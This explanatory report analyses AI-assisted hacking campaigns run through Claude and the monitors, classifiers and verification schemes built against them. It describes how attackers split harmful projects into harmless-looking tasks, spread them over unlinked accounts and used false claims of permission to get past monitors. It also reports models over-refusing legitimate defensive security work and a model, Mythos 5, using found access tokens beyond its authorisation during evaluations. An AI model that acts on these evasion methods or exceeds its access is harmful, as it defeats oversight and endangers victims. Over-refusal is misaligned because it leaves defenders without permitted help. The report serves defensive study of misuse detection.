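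The case that detection came early is much weaker for the extortion campaign, because victims learned of the thefts from the ransom notes. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant studied, victims most often found out from the attackers (44% of cases). Anthropic could have known before a victim did only if that victim had not yet received a note.

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign too late to prevent some thefts, and Claude worked so fast that even detection within two or three days might not have prevented the first of them. But spies often want to stay in a network for months, and a warning in September could have cut their access short. Whether it did depends on how quickly the victims acted and whether they found every way back in, neither of which is public. If Anthropic found the extortionist in June, it had two to three months to prepare for another attacker of this kind, but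 the espionage group still operated for up to two weeks before it was detected.

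## Why is an attack run by a coding agent hard to tell from legitimate work?

Anthropic's servers received the text of the espionage group's conversations with Claude, but the company took up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack to notice the group's activity. Companies hire security testers to do much of what the group did, so its commands were not suspicious in themselves. The group also split its attacks into tasks that each looked harmless, and attackers are presumably a tiny fraction of Claude Code's users. In response, a developer can ask for proof of permission, judge requests together, and check suspicious activity in stages.

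### The same commands, with and without permission

An authorised security tester scans a client's network, breaks in through a flaw, collects passwords and tries them on other machines. An intruder does the same, often with the same programs. The difference is the owner's consent, which is usually recorded in a contract that lists the systems to test and the dates. The commands don't show whether the owner consented. A developer can look up who owns an internet address, but not whether the owner hired the person attacking it. Even a contract pasted into the conversation could be forged.

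The only remaining evidence is the user's claim to have permission, which was false in both 2025 campaigns. A model that accepts every such claim will help attackers, but it can't reject them all without also refusing people who defend networks.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security work, using 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect networks. Leading models refused defensive requests that contained security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with closing a system's weak points and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Users who said they had permission were refused more often, perhaps because the models treated the explanation as a sign of bad intent. Yet attackers had used a similar claim to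 get Claude's help in 2025. Anyone can type such a claim, so it is poor evidence of either good or bad intent.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks built from published software flaws and hacking-contest puzzles. In each task, the model had to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit that used the flaw to do damage, such as taking over a server. The researchers counted explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept could be either, so three security experts graded each one from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack. Grades 3 and 4 counted as risky.

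Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through a developer's service, refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two closed models helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling a low-risk proof of concept from a high-risk one. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, rarely refused.

The experts also found the distinction hard to make. Any two of them gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time, and in more than one comparison in six they disagreed about whether a proof of concept was safe or risky. But the grades did reflect how much a proof of concept helps an attacker. A DeepSeek model could write exploits for 15 of the 27 flaws whose proof of concept had the highest grade, and for 26 when the researchers gave it the proof of concept. At grade 3, having the proof of concept raised its successes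 only from 14 to 17 out of 24. Two similar requests to show that a bug is real may therefore produce proofs of concept that differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

The benchmark's tasks are all constructed, and its grades depend on what an answer makes possible, not on who is asking. Under this grading, a safe model should always refuse to write an exploit, although authorised testers write exploits to show clients what an intruder could do. The benchmark can show that models are too cautious about safe work, but not how they should treat risky work by someone with permission.

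Excessive caution by AI models has already hindered a defender. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models then refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, and the company switched to open-weight models.

A developer can reduce this problem with evidence from outside the conversation, for example by checking who a tester is and where they work before allowing riskier tasks. Anthropic now does this for some users. But checking identity doesn't show which machines a tester has permission to attack. A verified tester could still break into a stranger's network, and someone could steal a verified tester's account.

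### Evidence that lies in the sequence

Anthropic wrote that each task GTG-1002's framework gave Claude's sub-agents "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The evidence of an attack was in how the requests fitted together, so a better classifier for single requests would not have solved this.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) makes the same argument with the example of fake remote workers, who ask a model for a cover letter in one conversation and for answers to interview questions in another. The developer has to compare many conversations to detect the fraud.

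In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how much seeing the earlier conversation helps a monitor catch misuse. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, some of which contained a harmful project split into a median of seven requests. A second language model, the monitor, scored each transcript for suspicion as it unfolded. When set to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, the monitor caught 78% of the split projects if it saw only the agent's current message, and 96% if it saw the whole conversation so far.

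The researchers also measured whether the alarm came at a useful time. In one transcript, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm between messages 25 and 68 counts as well timed. The monitor with access to the whole conversation raised a well-timed first alarm in only 17% of harmful cases. Most of its other alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

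The timing improved when the researchers told the monitor to judge what the agent was doing now instead of what the user seemed to want overall. It still caught 94% of the split projects, and the share of well-timed alarms rose to 43%. The best monitor they tested reached 50%. A developer trying to stop a theft would rather have an early alarm than a late one, so these scores may understate the monitors' usefulness. But honest users also take preparatory steps, and a monitor that reacts to such steps will interrupt many people who meant no harm.

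One language model wrote the agent's side of every transcript and made up the tool outputs, so the results may not apply to real intrusions. Real attacks also run much longer than the few dozen messages in these transcripts.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used hierarchical summarisation, its two-pass method for reviewing an account's activity, to monitor real traffic from an early version of Claude that could operate a computer's screen and mouse. In one example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the pattern of many clicks shows which.

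The first pass summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single request to the model, which writes a report on the user's activity and cites the interactions that support it. A human reviewer can check the cited interactions instead of reading everything. The model also has instructions to report obvious harm that isn't on its list, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

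Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-pass summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The team separately measured how many abusers the system caught, against its own reviewers' judgements, but didn't publish the result. Apart from known testers, the worst abuse the team had found was some advertising spam, so the study contains no evidence about intrusions. The method may also be weak on dual-use work, because the first summary records the user's intent. If it records a false claim of security testing as fact, the second pass may start from the same false assumption.

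### A few attackers among millions of sessions

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 95 malicious sessions and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
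|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate sessions | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

There are 95 true alarms among about 10,095, so under 1% of alarms are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take one person nearly 1,700 hours. Even if the detector found all 100 attackers, about 99% of its alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be real, the service would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000 legitimate sessions. The 10% false-alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed would produce a million false alarms.

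A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real. The second check can be slow and expensive because it examines only about one session in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If both use the same text and the same cover story causes errors in both, the second adds little.

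Anthropic built a system of this kind to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage replacement that uses less compute. The first stage is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The probe adds almost no compute because the model produces these numbers anyway. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model reads the answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The system then combines the two scores.

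The researchers ran this system alongside real Claude traffic for a month, without letting it block anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The two stages seem to make somewhat different mistakes. When hired testers tried to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores matched the language model's less closely than two language models' scores matched each other. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, the testers found one serious weakness in the complete system.

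A cyber classifier probably couldn't match that false-alarm rate. Few people ask about anything close to nerve agents, but programmers and administrators constantly ask for things that resemble steps in an attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given the same task. The table gives the results for the probe they selected for further experiments.

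| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an ordinary coding request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged a legitimate security request | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flagged a harmless conversation about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed an attack in a single request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed an attack built up over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe flagged legitimate security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. If errors were independent, a security tester who sent 50 such requests would have a 97% chance of at least one false flag, so a single flag on a tester's account is weak evidence of an attack. The probe's miss rate was also about three times as high for attacks that developed over a conversation as for attacks in a single request, so task splitting is a problem for this method too.

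Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the roughly 8% where the probe's result was unclear gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. But they tested their probes only on what users sent, and an agent's own commands may be easier or harder to judge.

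Both companies' studies used real traffic to test for false alarms and constructed attacks to test for misses. Google's attacks came from security experts and language models, and Anthropic's came from hired testers. This split is hard to avoid because nearly all real traffic is innocent. A developer can learn from it how often a detector flags honest users, but needs some other way of finding attackers to learn how many the detector missed. Neither study shows what share of real intruders a probe would catch.

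### How suspicion builds up

Weak evidence can become strong when there is enough of it. Suppose that the odds of an account being malicious start at 1 to 100,000, about the same as in the example above. Each task the account requests is slightly more typical of attackers than of other users, by a factor of 1.3. That would be true of a task that makes up 13% of attackers' requests and 10% of everyone else's. If the tasks are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.3, and the odds become even when

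1.3ⁿ = 100,000, which gives n = ln(100,000) / ln(1.3) ≈ 43.9.

After 44 tasks, the account is as likely to be malicious as not, although no single task gave much reason for suspicion. These numbers are all invented, but they show why the developer needs to keep a history of the account. A monitor that starts afresh with every session never combines the evidence from all 44 tasks.

Linking accounts matters for the same reason. If the 44 tasks are split evenly over four accounts, 11 to each, the odds that any one account belongs to an attacker are still about 1 to 5,600. A monitor that evaluates the accounts separately would rate all four users almost certainly innocent. Linking the accounts and counting all 44 tasks together brings the odds to even. Anthropic faced this problem with GTG-1002, which used many accounts.

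Because attackers can falsify their account details, Sun, Li and colleagues (*TwinGate*, 2026) tried to link requests by meaning alone. Their system converts each request into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for earlier requests from all users. They trained one part to give similar lists to requests with the same harmful purpose, even when their subjects differ. A second part, not trained for this task, helps avoid grouping honest users who merely share an interest. The system recognised more than 76% of the harmful projects and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

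That is a good result for a system with no information about who sent each request, but 0.2% of 10 million requests is still 20,000 false flags. The researchers also tested it on a constructed collection of 3.62 million instructions, in which language models had split up the harmful projects. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model and constructed tasks to conclude that a monitor can't both dependably stop split projects and rarely block honest users without reliable links between accounts.

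A monitor can also err by linking the activity of different people. If it treats four employees who share an office network as one person, it combines the weak evidence against each and may wrongly flag all four.

The figure of 44 is too low if the tasks are related, as they usually are. Someone who has scanned one machine is likely to scan the next, so the tenth scan adds much less evidence than the first. The factor of 1.3 also compares attackers with the average user, and most users are not security testers. Authorised testers may request the same tasks as often as attackers do, in which case the factor would be 1 and even a very long history wouldn't separate the two groups. A record of past requests helps detect an attack split into smaller tasks, but for dual-use work the developer needs other evidence, such as proof of permission or a list of targets that no real client would own.

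A single strong clue can replace many weak ones. A task that is 1,000 times as common among attackers as among other users is as much evidence of an attack as about 26 tasks that are each 1.3 times as common. A ransom demand might be such a clue, since few honest users need one written. GTG-2002 gave Anthropic clues of this kind, but usually after it had taken the data. Spies don't demand ransoms, so a developer has to recognise them mostly from activity that security testers also carry out.

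### The price of a faster alarm

A developer that doesn't want to wait for even odds can set a lower alarm threshold. With the same invented figures, the number of tasks before an alarm varies with the threshold as follows.

| Odds that trigger an alarm | Tasks needed | Innocent accounts for each malicious one at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 18 | About 1,000 |
| 1 to 100 | 27 | About 100 |
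| 1 to 10 | 36 | About 10 |
| Even | 44 | About 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 53 | About 0.1 |

Anthropic's two timed examples from the espionage campaign give a rough idea of what these delays could mean. Together they list 23 steps that Claude carried out, 14 to break in and 9 to extract a database. If each step counted as one task, an alarm at odds of 1 to 1,000 would come at step 18, after the break-in but before Claude downloaded the results from the database. An alarm at even odds would come near the end of a second theft.

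The early alarm might save the database, but it would also flag about 1,000 innocent accounts for each guilty one. Banning them all would be indefensible, and some would belong to people repairing a hacked network, who would lose their tool when they most needed it. Even human review would let a stranger read a customer's private code. A developer can use a low threshold to trigger another automated check and ban accounts only on much stronger evidence, but the attack continues while the developer gathers that evidence.

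Kramár and colleagues put numbers on this trade-off to choose their probe's threshold. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They counted a false alarm on a legitimate security request only two-fifths as heavily as a missed attack, because they considered occasional mistakes of that kind acceptable. This is reasonable for a service whose users are mostly not security specialists, but it means that specialists' legitimate requests are wrongly flagged more often.

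### What set GTG-1002 apart

A monitor cannot reliably identify an attacker by counting the techniques an account uses. The espionage group used 30 techniques, against a median of 16 in the study by Guru and colleagues, and they covered 13 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. But dozens of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk had a comparable range. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

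The tasks the group gave Claude were somewhat more revealing than the number of techniques it used. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, as GTG-1002 did, scored about ten points higher on average than those that didn't. But the group received the maximum score mainly because of how it chained the steps together, and the MITRE catalogue has no entry for this because it lists individual techniques. A monitor that converts a conversation into a list of catalogue entries would therefore lose the information about how the steps were chained.

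Anthropic is developing signals to detect long autonomous sequences, an agent's own decisions to move to a new target, and the use of outside tools during an operation. These should help distinguish an operation like GTG-1002's from the more common case of someone asking Claude to write malware. They may be less effective at distinguishing it from an authorised test, since a security firm can also have an agent scan a client's network, break in and continue from there. The study can't show how often the signals would flag such a firm, because it covered only users Anthropic had already banned.

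## What did developers change, and what have they caught since?

After each of the 2025 campaigns, Anthropic worked mainly on detecting such operations sooner. In April 2026 it began blocking many hacking-related requests before the model could answer, but exempted verified security workers from some blocks. Intruders have kept using Claude since the 2025 campaigns, and in the most serious cases Anthropic has described, they stole large amounts of data before the company stopped them.

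### From detection to blocking

By the time Anthropic (2025) reported the extortion case on 27 August 2025, it had started work on a classifier for that kind of activity. The espionage group's first confirmed attack may have come only days later. Anthropic hasn't said whether the classifier was running by then, or whether it flagged the group in mid-September.

In November, Anthropic added that it had improved its cyber classifiers and was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It published no figures for either, so outsiders can't estimate how much sooner these changes would have helped it catch the same group.

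Anthropic made the bigger change on 16 April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, the model came with classifiers that scan each request for prohibited or high-risk cyber content before the model can respond. In August 2025, Anthropic had blocked answers only in a narrow set of cases.

Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had also extended its classifiers and probes to the techniques most typical of the riskiest accounts it had banned.

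Anthropic explains its strictest rules in a post on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Classifiers label cyber requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. Prohibited work is openly criminal, extremely harmful or much more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual-use work is routine for security testers, but Anthropic blocks it on Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it trusts. Most of the work in the 2025 campaigns would fall into one of the restricted groups.

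| Work in the 2025 campaigns | Group | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning systems exposed to the internet | Low-risk dual use | Often allowed, but often blocked as a precaution |
| Breaking in, stealing passwords, lateral movement | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
| Hiding malware from antivirus software | Prohibited | Blocked |
| Exfiltration | Prohibited | Blocked |

Under these rules, a cover story like those used in 2025 is much less effective, because the classifier blocks lateral movement for everyone, whether or not they have permission.

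The rules have gaps, though. The list of prohibited work mentions extortion only in connection with encrypting the victim's files, which the 2025 extortionist didn't do. It also doesn't mention sorting files an intruder has already copied, which can look like ordinary data analysis. The list describes what the classifiers should block but doesn't show how often they succeed.

Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but resemble risky ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and accepts that doing so blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests.

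### Verification for security workers

The Cyber Verification Program is meant to reduce the disruption these blocks cause honest users. Anthropic checks who the applicants are and what security work they do, then loosens the cyber safeguards for those it approves. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares this vetting with the identity checks banks must make before opening an account.

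Suppose 1,000 honest testers and 10 attackers ask Claude to help them break into systems (these figures are invented). Blocking everyone would stop the 10 attackers but also obstruct all 1,000 testers. If 900 of the testers get verified, blocking everyone else would still stop the attackers but obstruct only 100 testers. The benefit shrinks if attackers can get verified too, because they would then face fewer blocks.

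The programme began with a single level of access. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced this with three tiers for its newest models.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
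| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Some activity remains forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable) and the mass destruction of data. So even a verified account shouldn't get help with a ransom demand.

The first problem for honest users is that they can be blocked too. When the AppSec Santa writer was studying a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that attacked Claude Code users, Claude refused to discuss how the worm stole their login tokens and referred the writer to the verification programme. In its list for Fable 5, Anthropic classifies taking malware apart for study as benign, so the refusal was a mistake by that standard. The blogger jcmunera warned security workers that Opus 4.7 might refuse requests its predecessor had accepted.

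Applying also takes time and effort. An individual needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must provide its registration details and follow security rules, such as replacing its API keys at least every seven days. Two days is a long wait for someone who has just discovered an intruder, although Anthropic doesn't intend to block basic incident response for anyone.

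Red Team Access is harder for small firms to get. A firm with no accreditation or published security finding in its own name needs at least two testers with offensive-security certificates and a business registration at least a year old. A lone consultant can't meet the two-tester requirement, and individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Even an approved firm needs separate permission to use its access for client work, which is most of what a testing firm does.

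Members also give up some confidentiality, because Anthropic wants to keep their conversations to look for misuse. The programme's early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. By the middle of the year, Anthropic let those using its API join through a separate workspace with retention turned on. In October it also admitted organisations exempt from the retention rule, for work on their own systems.

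Verification doesn't prove that a user has permission to attack a particular network. In-house teams applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is the applicant's own statement, and the published procedure includes no step in which Anthropic contacts each target's owner.

Two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show that attackers can have genuine credentials. One member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. A criminal in an extortion operation claimed that two of the companies he had extorted had paid him bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Defense Access is meant for bug bounty hunters, among others, so a criminal with a real record of reported flaws might look like a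 good applicant.

Such a person would still take a risk by applying, because Anthropic could connect a verified identity to the stored conversations, withdraw access and tell the authorities whose account it was. This should deter people who can be arrested more than it deters a state agency, which can set up a company and supply its staff with documents.

### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues' study gives a rough picture of how misuse changed before Anthropic introduced the new blocks in April 2026. It covers March 2025 to March 2026, so it can't show whether the blocks worked.

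Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the 832 accounts. The sample excludes abusers Anthropic never caught, and probably many it caught quickly. The researchers needed a detailed record of each account's activity, and an account banned after its first few requests has only a short one.

About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Showing that the coding tool attracts attackers would require comparing that figure with the share of honest users who use it. If most people who write software with Claude also use Claude Code, the figure is unremarkable.

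The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. The researchers add these components, unlike traditional cyber risk formulas, which multiply theirs and so give a total of zero if any one is zero.

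The difference matters for someone who creates a dangerous program by accident. In an invented example where each component runs from 0 to 10, this person scores 0 for threat, 8 for the model's contribution and 6 for possible impact. Multiplying the scores gives 0, while adding them gives 14 out of 30. The researchers wanted to keep such cases visible so that Anthropic could act on them. The score therefore measures how concerned Anthropic should be about an account, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean an attack was more likely to succeed.

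The researchers also checked how much the ranking depended on their judgement of each user's technical skill. When they removed that judgement from the score, the order of the accounts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order). The ranking therefore depends little on that subjective judgement, but this check doesn't show whether high-scoring accounts did more damage.

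The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledged that better detection might have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could raise the riskier share of banned accounts even if the attackers stayed the same. Suppose each half-year had 1,000 low-risk abusers and 500 riskier ones. If Anthropic caught 30% of both groups in the first half-year, it would have banned 300 low-risk accounts and 150 riskier ones, for a riskier share of 33%. If it caught 76% of the riskier group in the next half-year and still 30% of the other, it would have banned 300 low-risk accounts and 380 riskier ones, and the riskier share would be 56%.

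| Half-year | Low-risk accounts caught | Riskier accounts caught | Riskier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 of 1,000 | 150 of 500 | 33% |
| Second | 300 of 1,000 | 380 of 500 | 56% |

Better detection would explain the whole rise only if Anthropic became about two and a half times as good at catching the riskier accounts, with no improvement for the others. That is a large improvement for six months. If Anthropic became one and a half times as good, the share would rise to about 43%, which would account for a little under half of the reported increase.

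The timing makes some effect likely. The second half began around September 2025, just after Anthropic had started work on the classifier for extortion campaigns, and it includes the improvements announced in November. Both the classifier and the improvements targeted serious intrusions, so they should have helped more with the riskier accounts.

Detection can also affect the score directly, because the researchers calculated it from the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. If the classifiers got better at recognising dangerous activity, an account that behaved the same way in both halves could have scored higher in the second.

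Some evidence suggests that the attackers' behaviour also changed. Observations of people using Claude to look for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and observations of automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%, while observations of people developing attack tools fell by 12%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so the higher scores don't seem to come just from Anthropic recording more of what each account did. But the changes in observed behaviour are small compared with the jump in risk scores, and better detection of intrusions could have produced some of them.

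The growing share of riskier accounts also doesn't establish Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of attackers was growing. To show that, they would need an estimate of how many abusers there were in each half, including those Anthropic missed.

### Three successors to the 2025 campaigns

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of them resemble the 2025 campaigns most closely. Anthropic gives no start date or total duration for any of them.

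| Operation | Reported targets | Harm before Anthropic stopped it | Durations stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | No total | More than a terabyte stolen from one company; data taken from thousands of another's customers | Single breaches within hours; a theft of login tokens in about 34 hours |
| Russian-linked espionage (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organisations | Emails stolen from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records | Several days spent analysing one stolen system |
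| Chinese-speaking espionage group (GTG-10007) | Roughly 50 organisations | Student data, citizens' records and access to a retailer's live systems | More than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Anthropic caught several separate groups of suspected affiliates, each with its own tools and habits. One group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and digital keys that the programmers had left inside. A person could have written that search without AI, but the keys opened many kinds of systems, and Claude could work out how each one was organised.

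The worst thefts went through companies that hold other companies' data. An affiliate broke into one software provider, took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, an attacker used Claude to help get data from thousands of customers of a single provider. By comparison, the 2025 extortionist potentially affected at least 17 organisations.

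The criminals took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment-card records from a technology provider, then posted them on a public website to force a payment. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic doesn't say how many they copied.

Some of these breaches were fast. In one, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a review of the account the next morning would have come too late. The affiliates also used one stolen API key for further attacks over roughly three weeks.

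The Russian-linked group had similar aims to GTG-1002 but had automated more of the work around the intrusions. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

Its main targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and companies that make parts for military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component manufacturers and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. In North Africa it broke into a government technology authority and took the identity records, along with registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic puts the total stolen at hundreds of gigabytes.

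The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so that it could attack guests' devices. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described this method in a July 2026 report. Outsiders can therefore compare this part of Anthropic's account with another source, which they could not do for the 2025 campaigns.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations. "Hit" is too strong, because Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. The text of Anthropic's report also doesn't support another claim, that one of the group's automated processes ran for 130 days. That claim is also missing from the entries on the group in Miessler's *Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings* (2026), an AI-written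 digest that links each finding to a passage in the report.

The Chinese-speaking group probably worked from Changsha, and two of its members were undergraduates. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology company, and names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also showed that it could change a retailer's live systems.

The group's members had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, including while they were away. Anthropic calls the results of the most productive month "possible" discoveries, so some may have been false. But Claude tested its attack code against copies of the products in the group's laboratory, which should have exposed many of the errors that the 2025 operators had to find themselves.

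Anthropic writes that the group carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with the records from Southeast Asia. Perhaps an automated process retrieved those records without a person taking control. If so, the group did some of its damage outside China with even less supervision than GTG-1002, whose operators approved each break-in.

Anthropic banned accounts in the ShinyHunters and Changsha cases and says it disrupted all three operations. Without start dates, outsiders can't calculate how long detection took or compare it with the two weeks in 2025. The cases also can't show whether misuse is getting worse overall, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable. But a year after the extortion report, groups could still use Claude to steal data on a large scale before Anthropic stopped them.

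It isn't clear how many of these attackers encountered the new blocks. The report says they used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but doesn't name the versions. Some of the activity may predate April 2026, and some attackers may have used older models that accepted requests the newer ones refuse.

### The clean record of the best-protected models

Anthropic also wrote in its September report that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, its most capable and most heavily protected models. It mentioned their safeguards in the same sentence, which suggests the safeguards worked. The statement could mean that nobody misused these models for hacking, or only that none of the cases in the report involved them.

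If the safeguards stopped attackers, Anthropic should have records of blocked requests for ransomware, for example. A count of such requests would be good evidence of prevention, but Anthropic hasn't published one. Attackers may also have switched to a less restrictive model after a few refusals, in which case the safeguards kept them from using Fable and Mythos but didn't necessarily protect the victims.

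Limited access could explain the record just as well. In early June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before releasing it to the wider public. Most attackers could therefore have used a model of that kind for at most about three of the nine months that the September report covers. According to Anthropic, one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release and failed each time.

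The sample is also very small, with only six groups named in the cyber chapter. If Fable and Mythos handled 10% of all Claude use in the last three of the nine months, they handled about 3% of the total. If attackers also chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, the expected number of groups using those two would be 0.2, so finding none would be the most likely result even if the safeguards did nothing.

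Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during Anthropic's evaluations. In one, it found access tokens for a government property map and used them to request data directly from the server. Anthropic discovered this only through a review of old transcripts, which it began in July after a similar incident at OpenAI. It has since built tools to detect and block such behaviour automatically.

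No outsider was trying to misuse the model in these tests, and Anthropic may monitor its evaluations differently from its customers' use. Still, the company had the complete transcripts and overlooked the activity until it had a reason to search for it. An attacker hiding their purpose would be harder to find.

The one reported exception is that Anthropic found someone had distilled a Fable model, meaning they had used its answers to train another model without permission. So at least one group Anthropic wanted to keep out got access, and the company could detect some kinds of misuse of the model. The otherwise clean record is only weak evidence of good safeguards.

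### OpenAI and Google

Other developers also ban abusers and publish reports about them, but the reports are hard to compare because each company chooses which cases to include. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers propaganda rather than break-ins. The company banned groups of accounts linked to Russia and Iran that had used ChatGPT to support a fake think tank and fake journalists.

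CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts it had banned. The Iranian operation had placed nearly 100 articles in the about 15 months before the report, from July 2025 to October 2026. This suggests that Anthropic isn't the only developer that has been slow to detect misuse, although OpenAI may have found the accounts some time before it reported them.

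OpenAI also found that the Russian operators had asked its models for incidents they could falsely take credit for. A developer that measures harm from its own logs has to allow for false claims like these, since people who report to a boss or a client have a reason to exaggerate.

Google's measures look similar to Anthropic's. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, Google disables abusers' accounts and cloud projects, strengthens its models' safeguards and shares intelligence with defenders. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 adds in *Google威脅情報報告* that Google detects and blocks misuse of its Gemini models and uses what it learns to protect them better.

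The November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), however, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini. Its most striking case is a program found on a server that attackers had left exposed. The program used several AI models to compare software before and after a security update, work out which flaw the update fixed, and write and run an attack on systems that had not yet installed the update.

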